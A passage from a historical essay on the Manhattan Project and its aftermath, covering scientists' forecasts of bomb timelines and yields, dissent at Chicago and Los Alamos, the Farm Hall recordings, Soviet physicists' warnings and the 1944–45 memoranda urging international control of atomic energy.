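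Three or four years was a good estimate. The Americans took about three from that summer, with far greater resources. So the German physicists judged the engineering about as well as anyone, but their government reached the opposite conclusion to the American government about whether to start a bomb project. People in Chicago and Los Alamos could work out that Germany was capable of starting one, but they could not have learned from physics that it had decided not to.

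The essay concludes that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That may be right, but it is a harsh judgement of decisions made in 1939, when even a ten per cent chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was a strong reason to act. The case for acting was much weaker by 1943, when good intelligence would have been very useful.

### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

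The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues had written that, once the United States revealed the weapon, other nations might need "three or four years" to overcome its head start and eight or ten to draw even. Bush and Conant had given Stimson a similar figure in September 1944, but they were counting from that date, so their forecast was a year or two early. Groves had spoken of about twenty years.

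The disagreement was mainly about uranium and industry. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry and hoped to control most of the world's good ore. The Met Lab committee argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and that a country covering a fifth of the Earth's land very likely had large deposits of uranium. Groves knew far more than the committee did about what it took to build the plants, but his forecast was much worse.

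The committee was partly lucky. It expected Soviet scientists to repeat the American work largely from their own knowledge, but the bomb they tested in 1949 followed the design used at Nagasaki, which Fuchs had passed on. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* attributes the four-year pace to espionage. Without the spies, the test would probably have come later, but a delay of sixteen years is unlikely.

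The same essay describes a badly wrong forecast from the late 1950s. The account draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, but a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four. The Soviet Union could have built many more, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was doing so.

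| Who | When | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford | Sept 1933 | Atomic power is "moonshine" | First reactor, Dec 1942 | Refuted in nine years |
| Fermi | Early 1939 | 10% chance of a chain reaction | First reactor, Dec 1942 | One case cannot settle it |
| Bethe and Teller | Aug 1943 | Germany might have many bombs by the end of the year | Germany never built one | Danger overestimated |
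| Bush and Conant | Sept 1944 | Others need 3 or 4 years | Soviet test after 5 | 1 to 2 years early |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Others need 3 or 4 years after the bomb is revealed | Soviet test after 4 | Almost none |
| Groves | 1945 | About 20 years | Soviet test after 4 | About 16 years late |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 20,000-ton bomb in ten years | Trinity, five weeks later | About 10 years late |
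| Los Alamos staff | 10 July 1945 | Trinity: 4,000 tons | 21,000 tons (official); 24,800 (2021) | 5 to 6 times too low |
| Oppenheimer | July 1945 | Trinity: 200 or 300 tons | Same | 70 to 124 times too low |
| Kistiakowsky | July 1945 | Trinity: 1,000 tons | Same | 21 to 25 times too low |
| Bethe | July 1945 | Trinity: 8,000 tons | Same | About 3 times too low |
| Rabi | July 1945 | Trinity: 18,000 tons | Same | 14 to 27% too low |
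| Teller | July 1945 | Trinity: 45,000 tons | Same | About twice too high |
| Bravo's designers | 1954 | 5 or 6 megatons | 15 megatons | 2.5 to 3 times too low |
| Air Force and CIA | 1958 | Several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960–61 | Four | At least 50 times too high |

### Which way the errors ran

The scientists' estimate of their own bomb's yield was off by a factor of five, while Franck's committee predicted almost exactly when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, so the table does not quite support the conclusion that the scientists were good at physics and bad at politics. The committee treated the date as a technical question and assumed that the Soviet government would want a bomb as soon as it could get one, which was true of Stalin. The same assumption, that a rival will build whatever it can, was wrong about Germany in 1942 and Soviet missiles in 1958.

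Insiders mostly underestimated explosions and overestimated enemies, though Groves was an obvious exception. This may be partly because of what each group feared. People at Los Alamos feared a dud, and they chose low numbers to guard against disappointment. Anyone deciding how many ranchers to evacuate needed to guard against a high yield. Szilard and Fermi had the same problem in 1939, when each thought he was the one being conservative.

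These forecasts are a biased sample, because an ordinary forecast that was slightly off was much less likely to be repeated. Later writers quote the Franck Report's "three or four years" but seldom its "ten years hence", though both come from the same few pages. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is famous because it was so wrong, and Fermi's "ten per cent" because Szilard later told the story. Even the Trinity pool, in which everyone bet on the same question before the test, has this problem, because the published accounts record only a handful of the bets, nearly all by famous men, and they differ on Oppenheimer's.

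## How opinion formed inside the laboratories: recordings, memoirs and interviews

During 1944 and 1945, scientists at the Met Lab held seminars on what the bomb would do to the post-war world, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch summarized them. The Franck Report followed in June 1945, then a petition and a poll in July. Los Alamos employed the same kind of people, and they knew more about the weapon, but they produced almost nothing comparable before Hiroshima. The best-known exceptions are a meeting of about twenty people and one scientist's departure from the project.

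Most of what we know about opinion at Los Alamos comes from what people recalled later, sometimes after forty years. British officers secretly recorded a group of captured German physicists in 1945, and the recordings provide a rare check on how far such memories can be trusted.

### Why Chicago organised and Los Alamos hardly did

The usual explanation is that the scientists at Chicago had time to think and those at Los Alamos did not. Feynman gave a similar account of himself in a BBC interview shortly before his death. Byers reports him admitting, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined the project.

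But some people who had time to think put the question off. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by the Polish physicist who left Los Alamos in December 1944, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and felt that they should debate the bomb's use only after the test. The test took place on 16 July 1945 and the first bomb fell on 6 August, which left three weeks for that debate. Others wanted to wait until Japan surrendered, because they thought the bomb would save American lives, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide.

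The formal rules on discussion don't explain the difference. Oppenheimer had won his staff a weekly colloquium, and in a June 1943 memorandum, which Wellerstein reproduces, he sought a middle way between free exchange and Groves's compartmentalization. *The early development of neutron diffraction* reports that the Met Lab's scientific groups also shared information fairly freely with each other. The Army did limit meetings in Chicago, but the younger staff held their seminars anyway.

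The attitude of senior people probably mattered more. In Chicago, Franck and Szilard led the discussion themselves. Compton disagreed with them about the use of the bomb but still forwarded their report to Stimson. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged political talk, and his staff admired him. When Teller declined to support Szilard's petition in July 1945, he sent Oppenheimer a copy of his reply. Bohr talked about the coming arms race with anyone at Los Alamos who would listen, but took his proposals privately to Roosevelt and Churchill. When Einstein suggested alerting leading scientists in other countries, Bohr thought they should respect wartime security.

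Some likely doubters never joined. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham mentions two leading physicists, Max Born and Lise Meitner, who refused to take part in the project. Such refusals help explain why dissent was rare everywhere, but they kept people out of both laboratories, so they explain little of the difference between the two.

News of the Chicago debate reached Los Alamos. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's cyclotron group, travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier of technical information. He heard people there discussing a demonstration of the bomb, and he talked about it back at Los Alamos because nobody had forbidden him to. He didn't know that the Chicago scientists had made a formal proposal to the government.

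A comparison of only two laboratories cannot show how much each cause contributed. The contrast between them may also look sharper than it was, because the Chicago scientists wrote reports, while most of the talk at Los Alamos is known only from people's memories.

### Wilson's meeting on the "gadget"

Wilson described his meeting in a 1982 interview with the historian of science Owen Gingerich (*Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Nuclear Museum). He had been a pacifist before the war. In his early conversations with Oppenheimer, he asked why the Russians were not involved, and Oppenheimer changed the subject. Wilson's group came from Princeton and had a reputation for complaining, often about things like the lack of sidewalks. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). The title was a joke about the solemn lectures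 he remembered from Princeton.

Oppenheimer called Wilson in and warned him that Army intelligence would make trouble for him. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to the meeting. About twenty people gathered in the cold cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was won, or nearly won.

According to Wilson, Oppenheimer "dominated the meeting". He pointed out that governments were about to meet in San Francisco, on 25 April, to set up the United Nations, and argued that they would design the peace badly if they did not know atomic bombs were possible. The scientists distrusted the military and suspected that it would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They also thought that if they could build one, anybody could. They therefore agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate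 it, so that governments would at least know what they were dealing with.

The argument was serious, and Bohr had been making a related one. But it depended on a deadline that the laboratory missed. The delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test, and the work continued anyway. The argument also did not justify dropping the bomb on a city. Oppenheimer may have done more to settle his colleagues' doubts by coming to the meeting and arguing than he could have by banning it.

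Wilson was speaking thirty-seven years later and said he could not remember the meeting's exact date or title. He first said it took place after the war had been won, then corrected himself. If the San Francisco conference was still to come, the meeting took place before Germany surrendered on 8 May and was not a response to the surrender. He also said his support for a demonstration may have come from his trips to Chicago.

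Early in 1946, in *Co-operation or Chaos?*, Wilson wrote that he was now reading books on science and society that he might have thumbed through out of curiosity before the war. This suggests that his interest grew during the war, whereas in the 1982 interview he comes across as troubled from the start. Both could be true of a young pacifist who had not read much politics.

When Germany surrendered, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. The project's leaders had never treated Germany as the only reason for the bomb. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee had discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud. On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of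 it. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". Rotblat had left three months earlier, and Wilson's meeting had just happened or was about to, so official records of opinion inside the project could be quite incomplete.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Rotblat worked in Wilson's group, so the two best-known doubters at Los Alamos were close colleagues. He had come in early 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. In his 1985 essay he recalled Groves saying over dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

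Intelligence officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted it easily because the agents had included dated conversations he could disprove. They still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his papers disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

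Rotblat gave differing accounts of why he left Los Alamos, though people often tell it as a simple story of conscience. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* has him leaving in disgust "a few months" after Groves's remark, but the gap was about eight months. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, replying to Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, used Groves's appointment book to date the dinner to late March 1944 and wondered how much the remark had to do with Rotblat's decision. Rotblat himself told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who reported it in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that the news about Germany, not the remark, finally made him go. In a 1998 interview he had said that on arriving at Los Alamos he saw how enormous the effort was and realised that Germany was unlikely to match it, but stayed in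 case the Germans found a shortcut.

There is also some doubt about whether Rotblat left entirely by choice. His biographer Andrew Brown argues, in Wellerstein's summary, that the British partly pushed him out. In late 1944 Groves was angry that French scientists on the British side of the project wanted to visit Joliot, a known Communist, in newly liberated Paris. Chadwick could placate him by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than in the 1985 essay but "no less noble". He adds that Chadwick wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool to rebuild the physics department and collate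 data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. For some years Rotblat also taught physics to people he knew would work on Britain's bomb.

None of this makes the essay dishonest. Rotblat warned readers in the original that he had left out "personal elements" of some importance. His wife's situation was presumably one of them, which would make the cover story partly true. The date of his departure also supports his account, because American investigators had found the decisive evidence about Germany only the month before. He may well have wanted to leave at a time when it also suited others for him to go. If he kept his promise, his colleagues at Wilson's meeting could not have heard his reasons from him.

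### The recordings at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. They included Heisenberg; Hahn, who had discovered fission; and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist close to Heisenberg. On the evening of 6 August they learned about Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records what they said before any of them had time to prepare an account.

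The British officer in charge told Hahn about the atomic bomb first. Hahn said that he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and the officer had to calm him with alcohol. At dinner the others refused to believe the news. Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," and von Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. The BBC's nine o'clock bulletin convinced them. Walther Gerlach, who had administered the German project, reacted like a defeated general and went to his room, where the others heard him sobbing.

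They began almost at once to explain why Germany had no bomb, and their explanations conflicted. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not wanted to do it "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." They also disagreed about a meeting held six years earlier, in September 1939. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, recalled that everyone consulted there had said the work must be done at once. Von Weizsäcker, who had been there, answered that half of them were against it. Paul Harteck, a chemist, put the share at a third of those who understood the subject.

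#### How much uranium Heisenberg thought a bomb needed

Late that evening Heisenberg explained to Hahn how large a bomb would have to be. He started from the eighty or so doublings that take a chain reaction from one fission to 10^24, and assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions, in a random direction each time. After n steps of this kind, it will typically be √n step-lengths from where it started. So he calculated

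radius = 6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

and concluded that the bomb would need "about a ton". In fact a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons, as Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, point out, which was more than any bomber of the war could carry.

The method was also wrong. A bomb only has to be large enough for fission to produce neutrons faster than they escape through the surface, not large enough to contain all eighty steps. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 about 17 centimetres across, weighing some 50 kilograms, is large enough. Earlier that day, Hahn had asked why Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms and was now talking about two tons. Heisenberg declined to commit himself, and later admitted, "quite honestly I have never worked it out". He had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. On 14 August, after a week's thought, he gave his colleagues a much better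 calculation.

People have drawn different conclusions from this mistake. Goudsmit, of the Alsos mission, thought the Germans had failed because they did not understand the physics. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Bethe thought the later lecture proved that Heisenberg "did not work on a bomb", since he could have found the answer sooner if he had tried. The two readings are compatible, because someone who has decided that a bomb is out of reach has little reason to work out its size. The mistake is much harder to reconcile with the claim that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and kept the knowledge from Hitler, because he would have had to pretend ignorance to Hahn, in private, after the war in Europe was over. The figure of 50 kilograms that Hahn remembered remains unexplained. It is close to the right answer, but nobody has found a wartime calculation by Heisenberg behind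 it.

#### From the evening of 6 August to the later claims

The moral explanation emerged within about a day. On 7 August von Weizsäcker told the physicist Max von Laue that history would record that the Germans had peacefully developed a reactor under Hitler while the Americans and British made "this ghastly weapon of war". The next day the ten men agreed on a joint memorandum, in which they said that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Von Laue later called the agreed story the *Lesart*, or "version".

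Some of the German physicists later strengthened the claim that they had not wanted to build a bomb. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk published a bestseller, based on interviews with Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, in which the German physicists conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) recounts that Jungk later called the book an example of wishful thinking. It also reports that Bagge and a colleague published an edited version of the diary Bagge kept at Farm Hall. Their edits made it look as if the Germans had never thought seriously about a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" had not lifted a finger to help separate uranium-235. At Farm Hall he had also called it "absurd" for von Weizsäcker to say that he did not want the project to succeed. He said this might be true of von Weizsäcker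 but not of everyone.

The transcripts also reveal a mistake by a witness on the other side. Von Laue, who had done no weapons work and disliked the *Lesart*, wrote in a 1959 letter that he "did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view" when the others worked it out. He was recalling conversations at table, but the transcripts show that von Weizsäcker raised a matter of principle on the first evening and described the moral contrast to von Laue himself the next day. Many people who quote the letter against Heisenberg overlook that it is also a memory, written nearly fourteen years later.

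Heisenberg also wrote in *Nature* in 1947 that the material for his last reactor, in April 1945, had been "just insufficient", and that a little more uranium would probably have made it work. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, tested this by measuring surviving uranium cubes, tracing the other materials through wartime records and building a computer model of the reactor. The model closely reproduced the neutron measurements that Heisenberg's team took in 1945. Each fission in the reactor led on average to only 0.94 more, so any chain reaction died out. To reach 1, the Germans would have needed about twice the uranium and 2.2 times the heavy water, more of each than Germany had. Heisenberg may have believed what he wrote, since he was extrapolating from crude measurements, but his error made the project look closer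 to success than it was.

The Farm Hall evidence has limits. The British reused the discs, so no sound survives and nobody can hear whether a remark was bitter or a joke. They transcribed mainly what interested intelligence officers, and nearly all of it exists only in English translation. The prisoners were also frightened and exhausted. At one point Gerlach warned that there were things they must not say "in front of an Englishman", so he evidently thought they were alone. That is good evidence that they were not guarding their talk against the British, but they were still defending themselves to one another. The transcripts are much weaker evidence of what anyone had wanted in 1941 than of what each man said on 6 August 1945. In 1993 von Weizsäcker could still say that they confirmed everything the Germans had said in public.

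Before the transcripts were released, the historian Mark Walker had concluded that German officials and scientists thought a bomb would take too long to build for a war they expected to win quickly. He also concluded that the scientists did not conspire to prevent one. Most historians think the transcripts support him. Some of the physicists may still have been relieved that Germany had no bomb, as Hahn clearly was, but on Walker's account this was not why Germany failed to build one.

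### Warnings inside the Soviet project

Historians were first able to study Soviet scientists' warnings closely when Russian archives began to open in the 1990s. The most striking warning is a draft article from March 1954 by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear project, and three other senior physicists. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok published long extracts in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4*.

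The four scientists wrote just after the Castle Bravo test had spread fallout across the Pacific. They argued that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs, that the wind would carry radioactive material around the world, and that about a hundred explosions would make life impossible everywhere. They wrote that mankind faced "the termination of all life on Earth", and called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, who had helped with the text, sent it to Khrushchev on 1 April, with copies to the two other leading figures, Georgii Malenkov and Vyacheslav Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were known abroad and had nothing to do with the bomb.

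It was partly propaganda. Its stated purpose was to rebut President Eisenhower's proposal for an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use, which the physicists said would only spread the means of making bombs. It also overestimated the danger, or at least stated it with too much confidence. Atmospheric tests by all countries eventually released roughly as much energy as thirty Castle Bravos. The tests did harm but came nowhere near ending life. Still, the physicists were telling their government that nobody could win a nuclear war, which contradicted the Soviet doctrine that socialism would win.

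Malenkov had already said so publicly on 12 March, when he declared that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. Smirnov and Zubok think he may have seen an early version of the physicists' argument, but the physicists' draft article mentions events from late March, so he could have reached the idea another way. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him for the statement, and presumably one or both of them blocked the article. In April Malenkov had to say instead that a Western attack would cause the collapse of capitalism. The following January, at the meeting that prepared his removal, Molotov asked "Why then should we build socialism?" if everyone was going to die in a war, and said it would be better to hand out coffins.

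Within months Khrushchev had pushed both rivals aside, and by the Geneva summit of July 1955 he was showing that he agreed with the estimate of the danger he had earlier condemned. He may have believed it all along and used the issue against Malenkov. The physicists had put their case directly to the country's leaders, which Szilard never managed to do, but its reception depended on a struggle for power.

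Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, raised his objections in person. His *Memoirs* (1990) identify the test of 22 November 1955 as a turning point, according to the Nuclear Museum. He writes that at the dinner afterwards he proposed a toast, saying that Soviet bombs should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

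In 1958 Sakharov published an estimate that each megaton exploded in atmospheric tests would eventually kill about 10,000 people, through small doses of radiation spread over thousands of years. The government was willing to print this while it campaigned for a test ban. When it prepared to resume its own tests later that year, Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to fly to Yalta and ask Khrushchev to call them off, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against another round of tests. Khrushchev replied in front of the leaders and scientists present that Sakharov should leave politics to the specialists. Sakharov kept his post and continued to work on the bombs.

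This account comes largely from Sakharov, though Khrushchev's memoirs also describe Sakharov appealing to him against a test and failing to change his mind. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), explains why Soviet memoirs need checking against other sources. They have the usual faults of memory and vanity, but the writers also had to deal with censors, and most had seen only a small part of the project. A 1988 volume of recollections about Kurchatov never mentions Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the whole programme. An earlier biography praised Kurchatov's scientific intuition, but his reports, released later, show that he had been reading detailed intelligence about the American bomb.

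### Fieldwork at Livermore

Recordings and memoirs come from people looking back on a project, but the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons scientists while they were still at work. In the late 1980s he moved to Livermore, California, and got to know the weapons laboratory's staff through interviews, churches and shared houses. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and expected to find people who avoided thinking about the ethics of their work.

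In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson reported that most of the weapons scientists he studied at Livermore had thought about the ethics of their work. Their politics varied, and many were liberals or regular churchgoers, but they had come to share the view that the laboratory built weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Gusterson traced how new recruits came to this view. They waited months for a security clearance while investigators looked into their private lives. Once cleared, they could not discuss their work with their husbands or wives, so they could talk through a doubt in detail only with colleagues who had already settled it for themselves.

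The routine of testing shaped their worries too. A designer might spend years preparing a device for an underground test and worrying about whether it would perform as predicted. A successful test strengthened the designer's standing and the feeling that people had these weapons under control. Scientists at Los Alamos had more obvious reasons to fear a dud in 1945, during the war. Livermore's staff worked in peacetime, but they still worried about failed tests in a way that they mostly did not worry about nuclear war.

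Gusterson could watch people form habits that they seldom notice in themselves and rarely describe in memoirs. But he had no clearance, so he could not attend the classified meetings where staff might have raised technical dangers, and he could not establish whether their confidence in deterrence was justified. He also mainly met people who had accepted the job and stayed in it.

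## Memoranda sent to officials, 1944 to June 1945

A memorandum has a date, an addressee and usually a file copy, so it is better evidence of what a scientist thought during the war than an interview given forty years later. Historians can sometimes also establish who read it. Between May 1944 and June 1945, scientists warned American and British leaders in a series of memoranda about what the bomb would do to relations between countries. Nearly all expected the Anglo-American lead to be short, and most wanted an international body with authority over individual nations to supervise nuclear materials and plants.

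### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to discuss international control with Stalin before the bomb was ready. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would accept inspection and share in the industrial uses of atomic energy. The offer had to come early to look friendly, because it would look like coercion once the United States had a stock of bombs.

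Oppenheimer explained the plan this way in lectures he gave in 1963 and 1964, which The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form. He admired Bohr and was speaking twenty years later, but the wartime texts support his account. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) published parts of the memorandum he had written for Roosevelt on 3 July 1944. He had warned that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

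Bohr had no official standing to raise any of this, so he relied on two friends, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to the president early in 1944 and came back with an encouraging message, which Bohr carried to London in April.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May failed. According to Oppenheimer, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, started bickering, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Bohr tried to repair the damage in a letter of 22 May, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces as *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944). The letter was strikingly timid. Bohr praised the American factories, compared the physicists with alchemists, and assured Churchill that decisions belonged to "the statesmen alone". He raised the danger in one long sentence near the end, mentioning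 "eventual competition" over the weapon and the problem of controlling it. He did not name the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to do anything, so Churchill could not have learned from the letter what Bohr was proposing. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Roosevelt was friendlier. Frankfurter gave him the July memorandum, and in late August Roosevelt had a long talk with Bohr that left Bohr greatly encouraged. Three weeks later Roosevelt met Churchill at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, and the two men initialled a short record of their agreement. They rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and added that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* gives the full text ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project). In the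 third paragraph, the two leaders ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Oppenheimer thought Churchill and Roosevelt had completely misunderstood Bohr, who wanted them to approach Stalin privately, not make an announcement to the world. That seems right, but the misunderstanding probably made little difference. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill wanted a British and American monopoly that would secure the peace after the war. Telling Stalin privately would have threatened that plan as much as a public announcement.

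Bohr's choice of channel also hurt him. On 22 September Roosevelt met Vannevar Bush and Cherwell at the White House. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that the president was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how a judge had heard of the project. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr. But Bush thought Bohr's ideas included immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war, though Bohr wanted nearly the opposite of such control. Bush and Groves agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret work. Even so, Bohr lost his access to the president and never got the meeting he hoped for with Stimson. He wrote a second memorandum on 24 March 1945, but Oppenheimer did not know whether the president read it before Roosevelt died on 12 April.

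### Bush and Conant's memorandum to Stimson

The White House meeting alarmed Bush for a different reason. Roosevelt had talked about sharing everything with Britain after the war, and Bush could not say he disagreed because Cherwell was in the room. Neither Bush nor Conant had seen the Hyde Park agreement, which Roosevelt showed to none of his advisers. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it, which arrived with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

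Bush wrote to Conant the next day, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944), that the president's normal advisers on foreign affairs should "insist upon giving their advice even if it is not called for". He also reported that Roosevelt had asked whether to use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test in America. Bush replied that a threat was worse than useless unless the country was ready to carry it out, and that the question could wait. Roosevelt agreed. He had died by the time the Met Lab scientists raised a similar question nine months later.

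According to a further *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944), Bush told Stimson on 25 September that a closely held Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Russians to build a bomb in secret and lead to a clash, "say 20 years from now". He argued that open scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely, and that an international agreement was at least worth exploring. Stimson agreed with much of this but was very pessimistic about holding Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain it. He thought they should try anyway, even if they did no more than complete the record. Bush offered to draft a brief statement with Conant, and Stimson gratefully accepted.

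On 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant delivered a memorandum to Stimson. They forecast that any monopoly on atomic bombs would be short and warned that hydrogen bombs might follow. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. According to the Department of Energy, neither they nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

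Bush and Conant's advice still had some influence, because Stimson kept his post when the president changed. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), which he took to Truman on 25 April 1945, he wrote that it was "practically certain" the United States could not keep its lead indefinitely. On 6 June he described to Truman an international committee with complete power to inspect, very like what Bush and Conant had wanted.

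But Stimson had also changed the order of events, telling Truman that the United States would disclose nothing until control was in place. Burr notes that the two men also discussed what the Soviet Union should concede in exchange for a nuclear partnership, including settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. He adds that they meant to tell the Soviets about the bomb only after a successful test. Bohr had wanted early talks in order to avoid that kind of bargaining.

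### The Jeffries report and Szilard's visit to Byrnes

In July 1944 Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist who advised the Met Lab, wrote to Compton proposing a study of the field's future after the war. Fermi and others signed the resulting "Prospectus on Nucleonics", dated 18 November 1944, whose title used a word modelled on "electronics". Historians have usually treated the Prospectus as a forerunner of the Franck Report because it called for international regulation of atomic weapons. *Nucleonics*, Eilbert's Chicago master's thesis (2025), argues that this reading neglects the document's other aim of planning for reactors, nuclear medicine and research in the United States. The Prospectus was written for the Met Lab's own director and had no known effect on Stimson or the White House.

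Eilbert also suggests that the Chicago warnings may owe some of their fame to how they were archived. Franck's papers went to the University of Chicago, where the historian Alice Kimball Smith, herself an editor of the scientists' *Bulletin*, added notes explaining who had written what. Archivists then put most work into the collections that researchers already used. Personal and official papers were mixed together, which encourages people to see the documents as acts of individual conscience. Bush and Conant's memorandum is much less famous but probably had more influence.

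Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt in March 1945. According to Byers in the CERN Courier, Szilard wanted the president to weigh the long-range consequences of using the bomb alongside immediate military needs, and Einstein wrote a letter urging Roosevelt to see him. Roosevelt died before they could meet. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, a former senator whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. On 28 May, Szilard and two colleagues visited Byrnes at his home in South Carolina and gave him the memorandum.

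In his *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalled some fifteen years later that Byrnes had said Congress would want results for its money, that according to Groves there was no uranium in Russia, and that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage in Eastern Europe. The Department of Energy also reports that Byrnes held this view about the Soviets at the time. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy had made a bad impression. Two weeks after the visit, Szilard helped write a report that answered the points about money and uranium.

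### The argument of the Franck Report

Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on 2 June about the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up the month before to advise on atomic energy, including use of the bomb. In response, a committee of seven under Franck wrote a sixteen-page report in nine days. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had helped discover plutonium. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

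Franck and colleagues began by explaining why they were speaking up. They claimed no authority on world politics, but they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that scientists had often been able to offer some protection against the weapons they invented but could offer none against the atomic bomb, so protection would have to come from political agreement. The rest of the report considers how the United States might hope to be safe without such an agreement.

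Secrecy would work for a few years at most, partly because of what Soviet physicists already knew. The British also knew nearly everything, and the French could catch up quickly. In peacetime, the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related research. A monopoly of uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union probably had deposits and there were old ones in Czechoslovakia, outside Western control.

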